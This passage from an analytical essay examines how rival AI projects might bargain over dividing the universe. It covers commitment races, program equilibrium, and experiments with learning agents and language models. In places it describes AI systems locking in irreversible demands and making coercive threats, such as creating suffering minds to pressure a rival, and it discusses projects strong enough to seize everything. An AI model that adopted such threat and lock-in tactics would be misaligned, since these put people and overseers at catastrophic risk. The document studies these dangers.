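Schelling describes a different kind of reputation, which carries over from one bargain to the next. An insurance company is more likely than a private citizen to go to court over a claim, because it wants future claimants to take its threats seriously. The later bargain can also be with the same opponent. To stake its reputation this way, a party needs future bargains and an audience that can see whether it gives in.

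A permanent division of everything would weaken this reason to stand firm, because it would leave less to bargain about afterwards. It would not remove the reason completely, since the parties might have to keep settling disputes about how to carry out the deal for a very long time, and a project facing several rivals might settle with them one by one.

In 1998, Fearon argued that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, because a party that cheats can lose many years of cooperation. But he argued that it also makes a deal harder to reach, because each side will live with the terms for longer and so has more reason to hold out for good ones.

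Suppose a deal produces 100 units a year, and A can accept an even split now or hold out for 60 units a year. Holding out delays the deal by a year, so A loses 50 units. If the deal would end five years from now, A could gain at most 40 units over the remaining four years, so it should settle. If the deal would end a thousand years from now, A could gain 9,990 units, and a 1% chance of success would justify the delay. This calculation leaves out the risk that holding out leads to war.

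Fearon's point about holding out applies strongly to a permanent division, because the terms could never improve later. His point about enforcement may apply less, because the prospect of losing future cooperation might not restrain a project strong enough to take everything. If AI systems enforced the terms automatically, the parties would not need the threat of lost cooperation to keep the deal. In either case, they could have the stronger reason to hold out without gaining much from the help with enforcement that usually comes with it.

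Shorter deals reduce the stakes of each negotiation, but they leave the parties exposed to later changes in strength. Schelling suggests dividing a large exchange into small steps. If two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross, whoever gives second may be tempted to cheat. If they take turns making small payments, neither risks more than one payment. Projects could build trust in the same way, but only if no step gave one side an irreversible lead.

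### AI systems that lock in demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a modern version of Schelling's letters. Two AI systems can each build a successor that is locked into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60% before they learn that their demands clash.

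The danger depends on how long verification takes compared with the time between the two commitments. Suppose each system is equally likely to lock in its demand at any point in a 30-day period, and the other needs three days to verify it. Then there is a 19% chance that both commit before either can react. If verification takes one day, the chance falls to about 7%. But if each side wants to be first, both will commit near the start of the period, and faster verification will help much less.

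If AI systems can make absolute commitments more easily than people can, bargaining between them would be more like bargaining in Schelling's imaginary society, where the outcome depends mainly on strategy and on when messages arrive.

Absolute commitments could also make mistakes harder to undo. A human negotiator can retreat by reinterpreting a vague promise, or can help a rival do so without losing face. A successor with exact instructions might have no such way out. Schelling points out that even if an escape is possible, the parties may disagree about which one to use. If A and B had each demanded 60, both would want to cancel the demands, but A would prefer that B cancel first.

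Clifton therefore doubts that better commitment technology would necessarily reduce the losses from conflict. It could raise the risk of incompatible demands and encourage more threats. Even a perfectly credible system would sometimes have to commit before knowing what its rival had committed to.

If the first side to commit to a demand gets it, each side wants to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in a 2019 post. Learning about a rival can be a disadvantage, because a side that finds its rival already committed does best to give way. So each side may prefer to commit before finding out what its rival has done. Schelling noticed that someone who cannot receive messages has a similar advantage, since news of the other side's commitment cannot deter that person from committing.

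Intelligent parties that see this danger have a reason to be careful, but they may still conclude that they should commit. In the 90% example, both sides know that their attempts may clash, and each still does better by trying. Waiting is more attractive when a party that gives way keeps a good share, or when a party that commits hastily is likely to face an equally firm commitment from the other side.

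Another reply is that parties should refuse to reward commitments made to exploit them. If A knows in advance that B will never accept less than half, A gains nothing by demanding 60. Schelling agrees that obstinacy can prevent a threat, but only if the other side knows about it before committing. If A commits first and learns about B's policy afterwards, they fight. B's refusal is also a commitment to a demand, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as exploitation.

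A less rigid policy is to refuse only some of the time. Clifton mentions a proposal of this kind by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, meant for parties with different standards of fairness. Roughly, suppose B considers a 50–50 split fair, A demands 60, and breakdown is worth 30 to each. If B concedes two-thirds of the time, A expects 60 × 2/3 + 30 × 1/3 = 50, the same as it would get from the even split. If B concedes slightly less often, A does better by asking for 50. But this works only if A knows about the policy. If A demands 60 anyway, more than a third of such cases end in breakdown.

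Clifton suggests preparing instructions for an AI system's overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. Systems might also make conditional commitments, which depend on what the other side has committed to. These measures would have to be in place before developers lock in a demand, because even a cautious system could not undo it afterwards.

### Threats and the disagreement point

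A party can also commit to what it will do if the bargain fails. Schelling distinguishes a warning, which tells the rival what the speaker would want to do anyway, from a threat to do something the speaker would rather not do. A threat is meant to work without being carried out. The rival will believe it only if the speaker has arranged to have a reason to carry it out, or no choice, if the bargain fails.

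Because A and B have opposed values, A can damage B's goals without doing much damage to its own. If B cares about suffering and A does not, for example, A could use resources to create minds that suffer, which would be terrible by B's standards but might barely set back A's goals. If A would use its winnings this way anyway, telling B so is only a warning. The prospect already makes a fight worse for B, and A needs no commitment to make the warning credible.

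A threat changes the terms of a deal by moving the disagreement point. In the running example, a fight leaves 60 units for the winner, and each side is equally likely to win. Suppose A commits to spending six of those units, if it wins, on something B disvalues, and each unit spent this way is ten times as bad for B as a unit of its own is good. A's expected value from a fight falls from 30 to 27. B's falls from 30 to 0, because B still gets 60 if it wins but now gets −60 if it loses.

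B would now accept almost any share. Under Nash's bargaining solution, each side gets half the gain from avoiding the fight, so A ends up with 63.5 units and B with 36.5. A has gained 13.5 units from a threat that would reduce A's expected value in a fight by only three.

If B makes the same threat, the solution returns to 50–50, but a fight is now worth −3 to each side instead of 30, so both lose much more if the talks fail. Both would be better off without the threats, but if only one side gives up its threat, that side gets worse terms.

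A threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt both sides badly. Schelling points out that someone can threaten to smash an old car with a new one. A threat's size matters only if it makes the threat hard to believe, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Dividing a large threat into small steps can make it more believable, since a party that carries out the first few shows it is willing to continue. But for AI projects with opposed values, even those first steps could do serious harm.

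The breadth of a bargain affects which threats are possible. In Schelling's example, negotiators are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, and one side wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other side's representatives have no authority to discuss other goods, the threat has to wait. A bargain over every future use of the lightcone would be much harder to protect from threats this way, because almost anything either side could do would be relevant. Narrower talks might offer more protection, but they would rule out some of the trades that make a broad deal valuable.

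The target of a threat can commit too. Police officers who write a car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver cannot be talked out of issuing it, so threatening them is pointless. B could also make itself unable to give in to threats. This protects B if A finds out in time, but if A has already committed to its threat, the two commitments lead to the disaster that both were meant to avoid. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, are meant to reduce the damage in such cases.

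After a threat has failed, the party that made it gains nothing by carrying it out, except perhaps a reputation. A human might therefore relent, but an AI system that had made its threat credible by making itself unable to relent would carry it out anyway.

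## Whether AI systems that can inspect each other's commitments would avoid breakdown

People who commit to a demand have to convince others that they mean it, and they can rarely check what the other side has committed to. AI systems might avoid both problems. In the most optimistic picture, A's and B's systems show each other their code, work out who would win a war, and divide the lightcone accordingly instead of fighting. Anthony DiGiovanni calls this a "mock fight" deal in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. In the running example, each side would get 50 units instead of the 30 it could expect from fighting.

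Secrets need not prevent such a deal. Suppose A has a hidden weapon that improves its odds, but B could defend against it if A revealed it. In Clifton's solution, A discloses the weapon only after B commits to accept a settlement based on the true odds and not to use what it learns against A. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which this kind of conditional disclosure makes an efficient outcome possible but unconditional disclosure does not. Clifton cites a more general result that an efficient equilibrium always exists when parties can disclose information conditionally and make binding commitments.

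If AI systems had these abilities, neither private information nor an inability to commit would explain a war between A and B, but A and B would still have to choose the same deal.

### Programs that read each other

The theory behind this hope begins with *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which describes a game where each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player would do better by submitting a different one.

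In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the two partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. Suppose each submits the program "If the other program is identical to this one, work hard; otherwise, slack." The programs match, so both work hard. A partner who submitted a different program would get at most 6, because the other would slack. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though they play only once and neither cares about the other.

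Tennenholtz proved that the method can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could limit it to. All the players submit the same program, which contains the agreed plan and a punishment for anyone who submits a different program.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extended this to outcomes that require the players to coordinate their random choices. In one example, two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Tossing a coin for the 10 would give each player 5 on average. If they instead randomise separately, with the same probabilities, each gets at most about 3.1 on average, because sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does.

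Kalai and colleagues replace the coin by having each player submit a lottery and a number between 0 and 1. If the lotteries match, the players add their numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum. This gives a random draw that neither player can bias alone, and it decides the lottery. If the lotteries differ, each player falls back on the strategy that holds the other to 2. Clifton concludes from this theorem that if two parties have no relevant secrets, can make conditional commitments and can randomise together, at least one of their equilibria is efficient.

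Good programs of this kind are hard to write. A program that looks for an exact copy of itself will reject a rival that differs by a single space. Promises that depend on each other can also be contradictory. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, but no pair of prices keeps both promises. In other cases, more than one outcome is possible. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to match the other's move, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment instead of the move it produces.

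Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove the other program will, or that run the other program to see what it does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that an influential simulation-based method cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, even with two players. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give examples of designs that seem likely to defect against each other but cooperate, and others that do the reverse. An AI system that can read a rival's code may therefore still fail to predict what the rival will do.

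### Why an available deal may not be chosen

Even if A and B could write such programs perfectly, the theorems would not determine which deal they should choose. Each side can hold the other to 30 units by refusing every deal, so any outcome that gives both sides at least 30 is a program equilibrium. These outcomes include all 39 whole-unit divisions in the bargaining range, as well as breakdown, which gives each side exactly 30. However, Clifton thinks two parties who predicted each other correctly would be unlikely to settle on an inefficient equilibrium such as breakdown.

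A mismatch between two efficient plans seems more likely. Suppose A submits a program that gives A 60 units and B 40 if B's program is identical, and otherwise fights. B submits the same program with the shares reversed. Either program would have secured a deal if both sides had submitted it. But the programs differ, so A and B fight and each can expect only 30 units.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compare their commitments to contracts in an estate agent's office, where a buyer and a seller can each sign any of many contracts but trade only if they sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without communicating. They think talking would probably solve the problem, as it does in real life. But a house buyer can usually withdraw one offer and make another, while A and B might each have locked in a program before they talked.

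A designer could also limit which commitments are possible. Xiong (2018) claims to prove, in the unfinished paper *Commitment Design*, that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, in contrast to the folk theorem. Without an authority above them, A and B would have to agree on a protocol themselves, and if different protocols favoured different sides, they would have to bargain over which to use.

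A recent tournament illustrates how fixing the division in advance makes cooperation easier. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies in plain English and had a language model apply them to one another. In each round, one strategy either split a sum evenly or kept it all, and could base that choice on the other strategy's text. The strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first, while the one that always shared and the one that always took came last. No strategy could hold out for 60%, because sharing always meant an even split.

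Even so, two broadly cooperative strategies refused to share with each other because each treated the other as an offender. One takes from any strategy generous enough to let others exploit it, and the other takes from any strategy that would exploit a generous one.

### What the parties do before their programs meet

In Tennenholtz's game, both players submit their programs at the same time. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) also covers what the parties do beforehand. It divides their interaction at a time T, the first moment when each side knows the single program that the other has committed to. T depends on when the two sides choose their programs and verify each other's choice, not on an outside deadline.

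After T, the programs determine what each side demands and what it will do if bargaining fails. The programs can be elaborate. For example, one of DiGiovanni's demands everything if it can prove the rival's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half.

Before T, either A or B can make a partial commitment, which rules out some behaviour without settling the whole program. A might hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or write norms of impartial bargaining into a model spec that B can audit. A could then delay its final choice until it had thought more or could make more sophisticated commitments. DiGiovanni's model is an informal sketch of the kind of theory Kalai and colleagues had called for, in which commitments build up gradually and other players can observe them only in part.

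Each side can also open or close channels, such as a server both trust, that show it whether the other has committed. A side might close its channel to protect itself. Suppose A plans to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that it will follow the program. B might rush to commit to a high demand, but only if it expects A to find out and give way. A can show B that rushing will not work by closing the channel until A's program is ready. But B might do the same, and then both would commit without knowing what the other had done.

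A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* objected that overlapping demands need not end in all-out conflict. Suppose each side demands 51% and destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose little. But the same rule works badly when the demands overlap a lot. If both sides demand 60%, each ends up with 20%, less than the 30 units it could expect from a fight in the running example.

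### Reading the other program first

DiGiovanni asks in a follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, why parties that can make credible conditional commitments, and have no secrets about their strength, would ever make incompatible demands. He considers three ways they might avoid this: one side reads the other's program before choosing its own, one side's program lowers its demand if the demands clash, or both sides reason so similarly that their choices match. He gives no figures, but the running example can supply them.

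Suppose each side chooses between two programs. A firm program demands 60 units whatever the other side does. A flexible program also starts by demanding 60, but if the demands clash, it accepts 40 against a firm program and splits evenly with another flexible one. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B is flexible | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A is firm** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

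Suppose also that each side sees a one-in-four chance that the other will be firm. If B commits to a firm program without looking, it expects 60 × 3/4 + 30 × 1/4 = 52.5 units.

If B reads A's program first, it can do better by being flexible when A is firm and firm when A is flexible. It then expects 40 × 1/4 + 60 × 3/4 = 55 units and never has to fight.

But A can anticipate this. If B looks at A's program, B probably intends to adapt to it, so A gains by demanding 60 if B has looked. A could write this rule into its program, or it could watch the server and lock in a firm program as soon as B opens the file. Either way, B gets 40 if it looks. If B thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that an otherwise flexible A would use one of these tactics, B expects more from committing to a firm program without looking. A may reason the same way about B. If both commit to firm programs without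 looking, each gets 30.

B could avoid this by looking in secret, but A would have little reason to register its program on a server that did not report who had looked. DiGiovanni notes that B's choice also depends on its values, its tolerance for risk and its chances in a fight. If extra units are worth much less to B once it has 40, it might prefer to look and accept the worse deal.

### Giving way when demands clash

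B could instead choose the flexible program without looking, and would then never fight. With the same beliefs, this is worth 50 × 3/4 + 40 × 1/4 = 47.5 units, five fewer than the firm program. If A makes the same calculation, both choose to be firm.

B would have an even stronger reason to be firm if A's program accepted 40 from a firm program but demanded 60 from any program it recognised as flexible. Because A can read B's program, B would then get 60 if it is firm but only 40 if it is flexible. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the same concern about its example of two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60%. Each could promise to back down if it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment, but it might keep its own commitment unconditional because it expects its rival to exploit such a promise.

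Conditional commitments can thus recreate the problem they were meant to solve. The payoffs in the table are the same as in the Chicken-like version of the 60/40 game, but the parties now choose programs instead of demands.

Clifton suggests adding layers of bargaining. If two commitments clash, the parties try to resolve the clash by bargaining again, and so on. DiGiovanni discusses a procedure by Yudkowsky that works somewhat like this. When two sides reject each other's terms, each makes successive offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, until they reach a deal that wastes something but is still better than a fight. Neither side gains from starting with a larger demand.

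The difficulty is getting both sides to take part. A may refuse if it is confident that B would otherwise back down, because B might demand more once it knew that a clash would not lead to a damaging fight. B could promise not to demand more, but A would have to verify what B would have demanded if A had refused. Renegotiation programs avoid some of these weaknesses. They are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.

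### Reasoning alike

A and B might coordinate without inspecting each other's commitments if they thought so alike that each could treat its own choice as strong evidence of the other's. If they are certain to choose alike, each gets 30 units by being firm and 50 by being flexible, so both choose to be flexible. This reasoning relies on an acausal decision theory, which allows an agent to consider the connection between their choices even though neither choice causes the other.

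Even a modest chance that the two sides think alike could be enough to prevent a fight, provided both sides recognised it and acted on it. Suppose B thinks there is a probability *s* that A's choice will match its own, and otherwise a one-in-four chance that A is firm. Being firm is then worth 30*s* + 52.5(1 − *s*) to B, and being flexible is worth 50*s* + 47.5(1 − *s*). Being flexible is therefore better if *s* is above 1/5.

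DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory would make two systems match even this closely. They could accept the same theory but model the bargain differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when exact calculation is impossible. They might also have different information when they commit.

He accepts that highly capable systems tend to converge on the best way to solve many kinds of problem. But the best way to bargain depends on the other party, so a system that had mostly dealt with accommodating partners and one that had mostly dealt with stubborn ones would have good reason to develop different methods. The systems might also have to bargain before they were capable enough to converge.

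DiGiovanni therefore expects several clusters of rational agents, where agents are similar enough to predict each other accurately only within their own cluster. Two projects that built their negotiators from the same underlying model might fall within one cluster. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, points to a preprint on whether signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. But Tewolde's research agenda grew out of work on social dilemmas, where the players often agree on which outcome would be better for all. Coordination is harder when each side prefers a different efficient outcome.

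Updateless decision theory may not solve the problem either. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. Such an agent could abandon a commitment it made only because it had overlooked a fairer rule. But if each side refuses to let the other's demand influence its own, they are in effect choosing simultaneously again, and each will hold firm if it expects the other to give way.

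### Whether better predictions would prevent a clash

Tennenholtz, and Kalai and colleagues, proved that programs or commitments can make efficient outcomes available as equilibria. But DiGiovanni argues informally that parties might still make incompatible demands, depending on what the parties believe. In the example above, if each side thought the other was more likely than not to be firm, both would be flexible and split the prize evenly.

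DiGiovanni objects to the view that greater capabilities guarantee peace. But he thinks miscoordination is probably avoidable, and that rational parties probably don't have to risk a damaging conflict. In an earlier post, he predicts that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and that very aggressive demands will not be the norm because more rivals will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

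Calibrated agents, whose estimates match how often things happen, might still make these mistakes, because a bargain over the lightcone would happen only once. A and B could study each other's past behaviour, and there are formal results on how rational players can learn to play an equilibrium. But the best known, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993, is about players who meet repeatedly.

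DiGiovanni replies that a party's past behaviour may not reveal how it will act in this bargain. Suppose B backed down in ten earlier disputes. It did so because of what it believed about its rivals then, and those beliefs may have changed. The stakes were probably much lower, and a court or government may have limited what either side could do. From this record, A could reasonably predict either that B will back down again or that it will now stand firm.

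This reply is convincing about a first bargain on this scale, but advanced systems might still predict each other much better than people do. They could, for example, run detailed simulations or examine many copies of a rival's system. Better estimates would prevent clashes caused by overconfidence on both sides, but even well-calibrated estimates would not prevent every clash. In this game's mixed equilibrium, each side correctly expects the other to be firm half the time, and bargaining still breaks down a quarter of the time.

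Each side may also have a reason to avoid learning more about the other, because if A can tell that B knows A's program, A can demand more from B. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for expecting a Nash equilibrium that accounts for this incentive. He would instead start from what each side could plausibly believe about the other, and treat the other's choice as one more uncertain fact about the world.

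### Whether enforcement is the bigger problem

Enforcement may matter more than bargaining. Many failures of cooperation between people seem to happen because nobody can hold the others to a deal. Large companies lose money when employees avoid work or managers expand their departments for status. Everyone might be better off if they all stopped, but an agreement to stop would be hard to enforce.

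A bargain to avoid war also needs enforcement. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning a war against B, and the two sides could instead roll a ten-sided die for the whole lightcone, with nine faces for A and one for B. If B wins the roll and nothing binds A to the result, A can start the war anyway. B would then have to win both the roll and the war, which cuts its chance of getting the lightcone from 10% to 1%, so it has no reason to agree to the roll.

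If this is the main reason deals fail, AI systems that could bind themselves would gain a lot. But a binding agreement helps only after the parties have chosen its terms. Suppose a war would destroy 40 of the 100 units, so that A expects 54 units from fighting and B expects 6. If both have linear values, each would prefer a binding roll of a ten-sided die to fighting if A wins on six to nine of its faces. They would disagree about the number, because A would want nine while B would want A to have six.

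## What people, learning agents and language models do

*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* reports that, since at least 1881, some economists have argued that pure bargaining games are fundamentally indeterminate. Experiments can show which divisions people and machines choose, and how much they lose when their demands are incompatible. Nobody can reproduce the stakes of a bargain over the lightcone in a laboratory, but some experiments isolate one feature of such a bargain, such as unequal payoffs or negotiators trained on different ideas of fairness.

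### Which gains people compare

In 1979, the economists Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of people bargain over lottery tickets instead of money. Someone who got 60% of the tickets had a 60% chance of winning their prize, and the two people in a pair could have different prizes. If they failed to agree, neither won.

The tickets let Roth and Malouf test bargaining theories without knowing how each person felt about risk, because a person's chance of winning measures their utility. A larger prize changes only the units of that measure. Neither Nash's rule nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's depends on the units, so both predict an even split of the tickets whatever the prizes are.

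People who knew only their own prize tended to split the lottery tickets evenly. When they knew both prizes, agreements moved towards equal average winnings. Suppose A could win $20 and B could win $5. An even split would be worth $10 on average to A and $2.50 to B, whereas giving A 20% of the tickets and B 80% would be worth $4 to each. If A insists on half the tickets and B insists on 80%, their demands add up to 130%, so they can't both be met.

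*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) supported these findings with a further experiment. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) separated the effects of what each bargainer knew. Whether the person with the smaller prize knew both prizes mattered most, since that person gained from comparing them. Pairs also failed to agree more often when they lacked a shared understanding of who knew what.

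If AI systems could inspect each other's goals, this would remove one cause of conflict but also give them more comparisons to disagree about.

### Small differences in payoff

People are good at coordinating when they don't mind which outcome they coordinate on. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested how well people coordinate when their interests conflict. In one game, they asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers. In the symmetric version, both players earned the same amount wherever they met. In the asymmetric version, one player earned slightly more at one building, and the other player earned slightly more at the other.

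When payoffs were equal, people often coordinated by choosing the option whose name stood out. Even a very small difference in payoffs made this much less effective, and many pairs failed to match. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead about each other (level-k thinking) instead of playing an equilibrium.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger stakes made people try harder to coordinate when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. With unequal payoffs, people coordinated about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts.

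Suppose A gets 60 and B gets 40 if they meet at A's favourite place, the reverse if they meet at B's, and both get nothing if they miss each other. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite 60% of the time, and they miss each other 52% of the time. Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change these probabilities. The laboratory stakes were tiny, but the experimental results agreed with the theory, which is a reason to doubt that the size of the lightcone would by itself lead two projects to coordinate.

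These experiments are less discouraging about an even split, because their focal points came from names unrelated to what anyone earned. Crawford and colleagues note that Schelling thought focal points could also come from the payoffs themselves, earlier conversation or shared history. Focal points of these kinds could still help two evenly matched projects, but unequal projects are more like the people who knew that their lottery prizes were unequal.

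Some people also hold out to appear stubborn, as the reputational model predicts. In an experiment Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer published in 2015, people imitated computer players programmed never to lower their demands.

### Agents trained to be fair in different ways

Experiments with learning agents show how systems that are each built to cooperate can clash. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues trained small neural networks by trial and error, then paired agents from separate training runs. The networks were primitive by current standards.

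In LOLA, one of the training methods, each agent learns while taking into account how its own behaviour affects what the other learns. The method includes no definition of fairness. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from different runs cooperated with each other. In a repeated version of the uneven choice between Bach and Stravinsky, every run reached an efficient outcome, but different runs reached different ones, so agents that had coordinated perfectly with their training partners could fail with agents from other runs. Two developers could therefore produce negotiators with incompatible habits without either having chosen a principle of fairness.

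The other method gives each agent a welfare function, a rule for scoring how good an outcome is for both players together. Stastny and colleagues used one that adds up the players' rewards and another that also penalises inequality. Each agent learns to play its part in the outcome that its welfare function scores highest, and punishes a partner that seems to be cheating.

These agents were tested in a game where two players move around a grid collecting coins. The players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and these shared coins benefit one player more than the other. Each of the other coins has a colour, and only the player of that colour can collect it. The players get the largest total payoff by always taking the shared coins. They can divide the payoff more equally if the player who gains less from the shared coins sometimes takes a coin of their own.

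Scores in the table range from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best outcome by either rule). An agent marked "either" can switch between the two rules.

| | Second agent: largest total | Second agent: more equal | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: largest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: more equal** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

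When the two agents followed different rules, they failed almost completely in one arrangement, scoring 0.12, but scored 0.92 when the rules were swapped, so the difference hardly mattered there. This is probably because the game is lopsided. In the first arrangement, each agent probably followed the rule that favoured its own side. After the swap, each would have followed the rule that favoured the other side, so neither asked for too much. If so, disagreements are most dangerous when each party's sincere principle also serves its interests.

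Punishment made the problem worse, because some agents treated a partner following a different fair rule as a cheat and retaliated. Stastny and colleagues therefore built an agent that first checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another rule on its list. If it does, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules. When one of the two agents in the bad arrangement could adapt this way, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

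However, a flexible agent can be exploited. An agent that accepts either rule will end up following its partner's rule if the partner accepts only one. Each developer would therefore like the other side's agent to be the flexible one, so they face the same problem as when choosing between a firm and a flexible program. Stastny and colleagues also argue that the conflict between being flexible and avoiding exploitation is unavoidable in games of this kind. If an agent's policy does well against partners with many different rules, some partner can exploit it, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium.

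The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, and their designers had given them a short list of rules. Real negotiators might lack this help. Two AI projects with opposed values might not even agree on which rules belonged on the list.

Early language models were exploitable too. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) adapted the board game Diplomacy so that seven players earn points by holding territory with as few military units as possible. They tested models including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 in games lasting ten simulated years, with several rounds of messages before each move. Most of the models did well by disarming together, but a player designed to exploit them could do so easily. The models are long out of date, and the scores do not separate failures to agree on a division from other mistakes.

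### Dividing a board without talking

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that can be used to calculate how much players lose by making incompatible claims. In a game called the Bargaining Table, two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to blue or orange. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value.

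Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer had already collected choices from 93 university students. Aharon and colleagues paired these with choices by GPT-oss-120B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, so the model and the students never interacted. They compared the model with two simple strategies, one that assigns each disc to the nearer player and one that claims every disc.

The payoffs show how much of the prize was in dispute, although Aharon and colleagues do not report the figure in this form. When both players claim everything, each loses 20.8 points over the ten boards. This loss is a fifth of the discs' value, so the discs are worth 104 points in total. A dispute over a disc worth 10 points leaves the pair 14 points worse off, because they miss out on the 10 and lose two points each. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

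| Blue player | Orange player | Blue's points | Orange's points | Total | Value in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 36% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Student | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 30% |
| Nearest player gets each disc | Student | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 26% |
| Claims everything | Student | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 53% |
| Claims everything | Claims everything | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 | 100% |

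Two students who could not talk to each other therefore lost about half of what was available, and replacing one of them with the model reduced the loss modestly, to about 42%.

The table also shows why moderation might not last. Against students, a blue player that claimed everything scored about eight points more than the model did, while its partner's score was negative. As in Chicken, this strategy succeeds only if the other player gives way. If both players claimed everything, each would lose 20.8 points, so a player who expects its rival to do so would do better to hand over every disc and score zero.

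Aharon and colleagues also told GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff. It earned 27.3 points on average, slightly less than the 28.5 it earned without the instruction, and the students' share hardly changed. The model may have predicted that claiming more would cause too many disputes, or it may have failed to find a way to take advantage of the students. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

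A smaller version of the model, GPT-oss-20B, earned almost the same score as the larger one, but its human partners averaged 18.8 points, compared with 32.0 for those paired with the larger model. A developer who compared the two models only by their own scores in this game would have seen little difference.

Distance gave both players an obvious clue about who should get each disc. A and B would have no such clue for most of the lightcone, because two projects on Earth are equally far from every other galaxy.

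### What stands out to a model

Aharon and colleagues also tested whether models notice the same focal points as people. They reused questions from studies in Amsterdam and Nottingham in which people tried to choose the same item from a list as an unseen partner. The partners' interests did not conflict in any of these questions.

The score is 1 if players match no more often than chance and 2 if they match twice as often. People in Nottingham scored 2.18. Models from Meta's Llama family scored 2.50 when paired with one another, and models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 2.14. When Aharon and colleagues mixed models from different families, the models scored clearly lower than people. Mixing people with GPT-oss-120B lowered the score by 0.87 compared with people alone.

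Some of the differences are easy to understand. Asked to match a partner on one of five prizes, people overwhelmingly chose "win money", while the models most often chose "win chocolate". When the list was 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000 because it stood out to them, but models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then picked the first item on the list, although Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the order. When they told it to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league. Reasoning longer gave it more reasons to choose from but did not help it work out which one its partner would find most obvious.

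These results fit DiGiovanni's expectation that agents will form clusters and predict well only the agents in their own cluster. They also weaken the hope that more intelligent systems will converge on one bargaining rule by thinking harder. But the models could not talk to each other, and a prompt about local culture raised their scores considerably. Two projects could similarly give their systems a shared hint about how to divide things, if they agreed on the hint.

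### Demands and games of Chicken

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In one of these, the demand game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and neither gets anything if their demands total more than 100. The models usually played a game for ten rounds and could see what had happened in earlier rounds.

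When the 16 mostly smaller and cheaper models played each other, their average demands fell between 32% and 51%. Anthropic's models averaged 32–41%, and OpenAI's newest models averaged more. If two models each demanded 41 of the 100 tokens, 18 would go unclaimed, so on average the models seem more likely to leave tokens unclaimed than to demand more than the total.

However, Affonso does not report how often the two demands added up to more than 100, and average demands don't show this. A model that asked for 30 half the time and 70 the other half would average 50, but two such models choosing independently would both ask for 70, and so get nothing, a quarter of the time.

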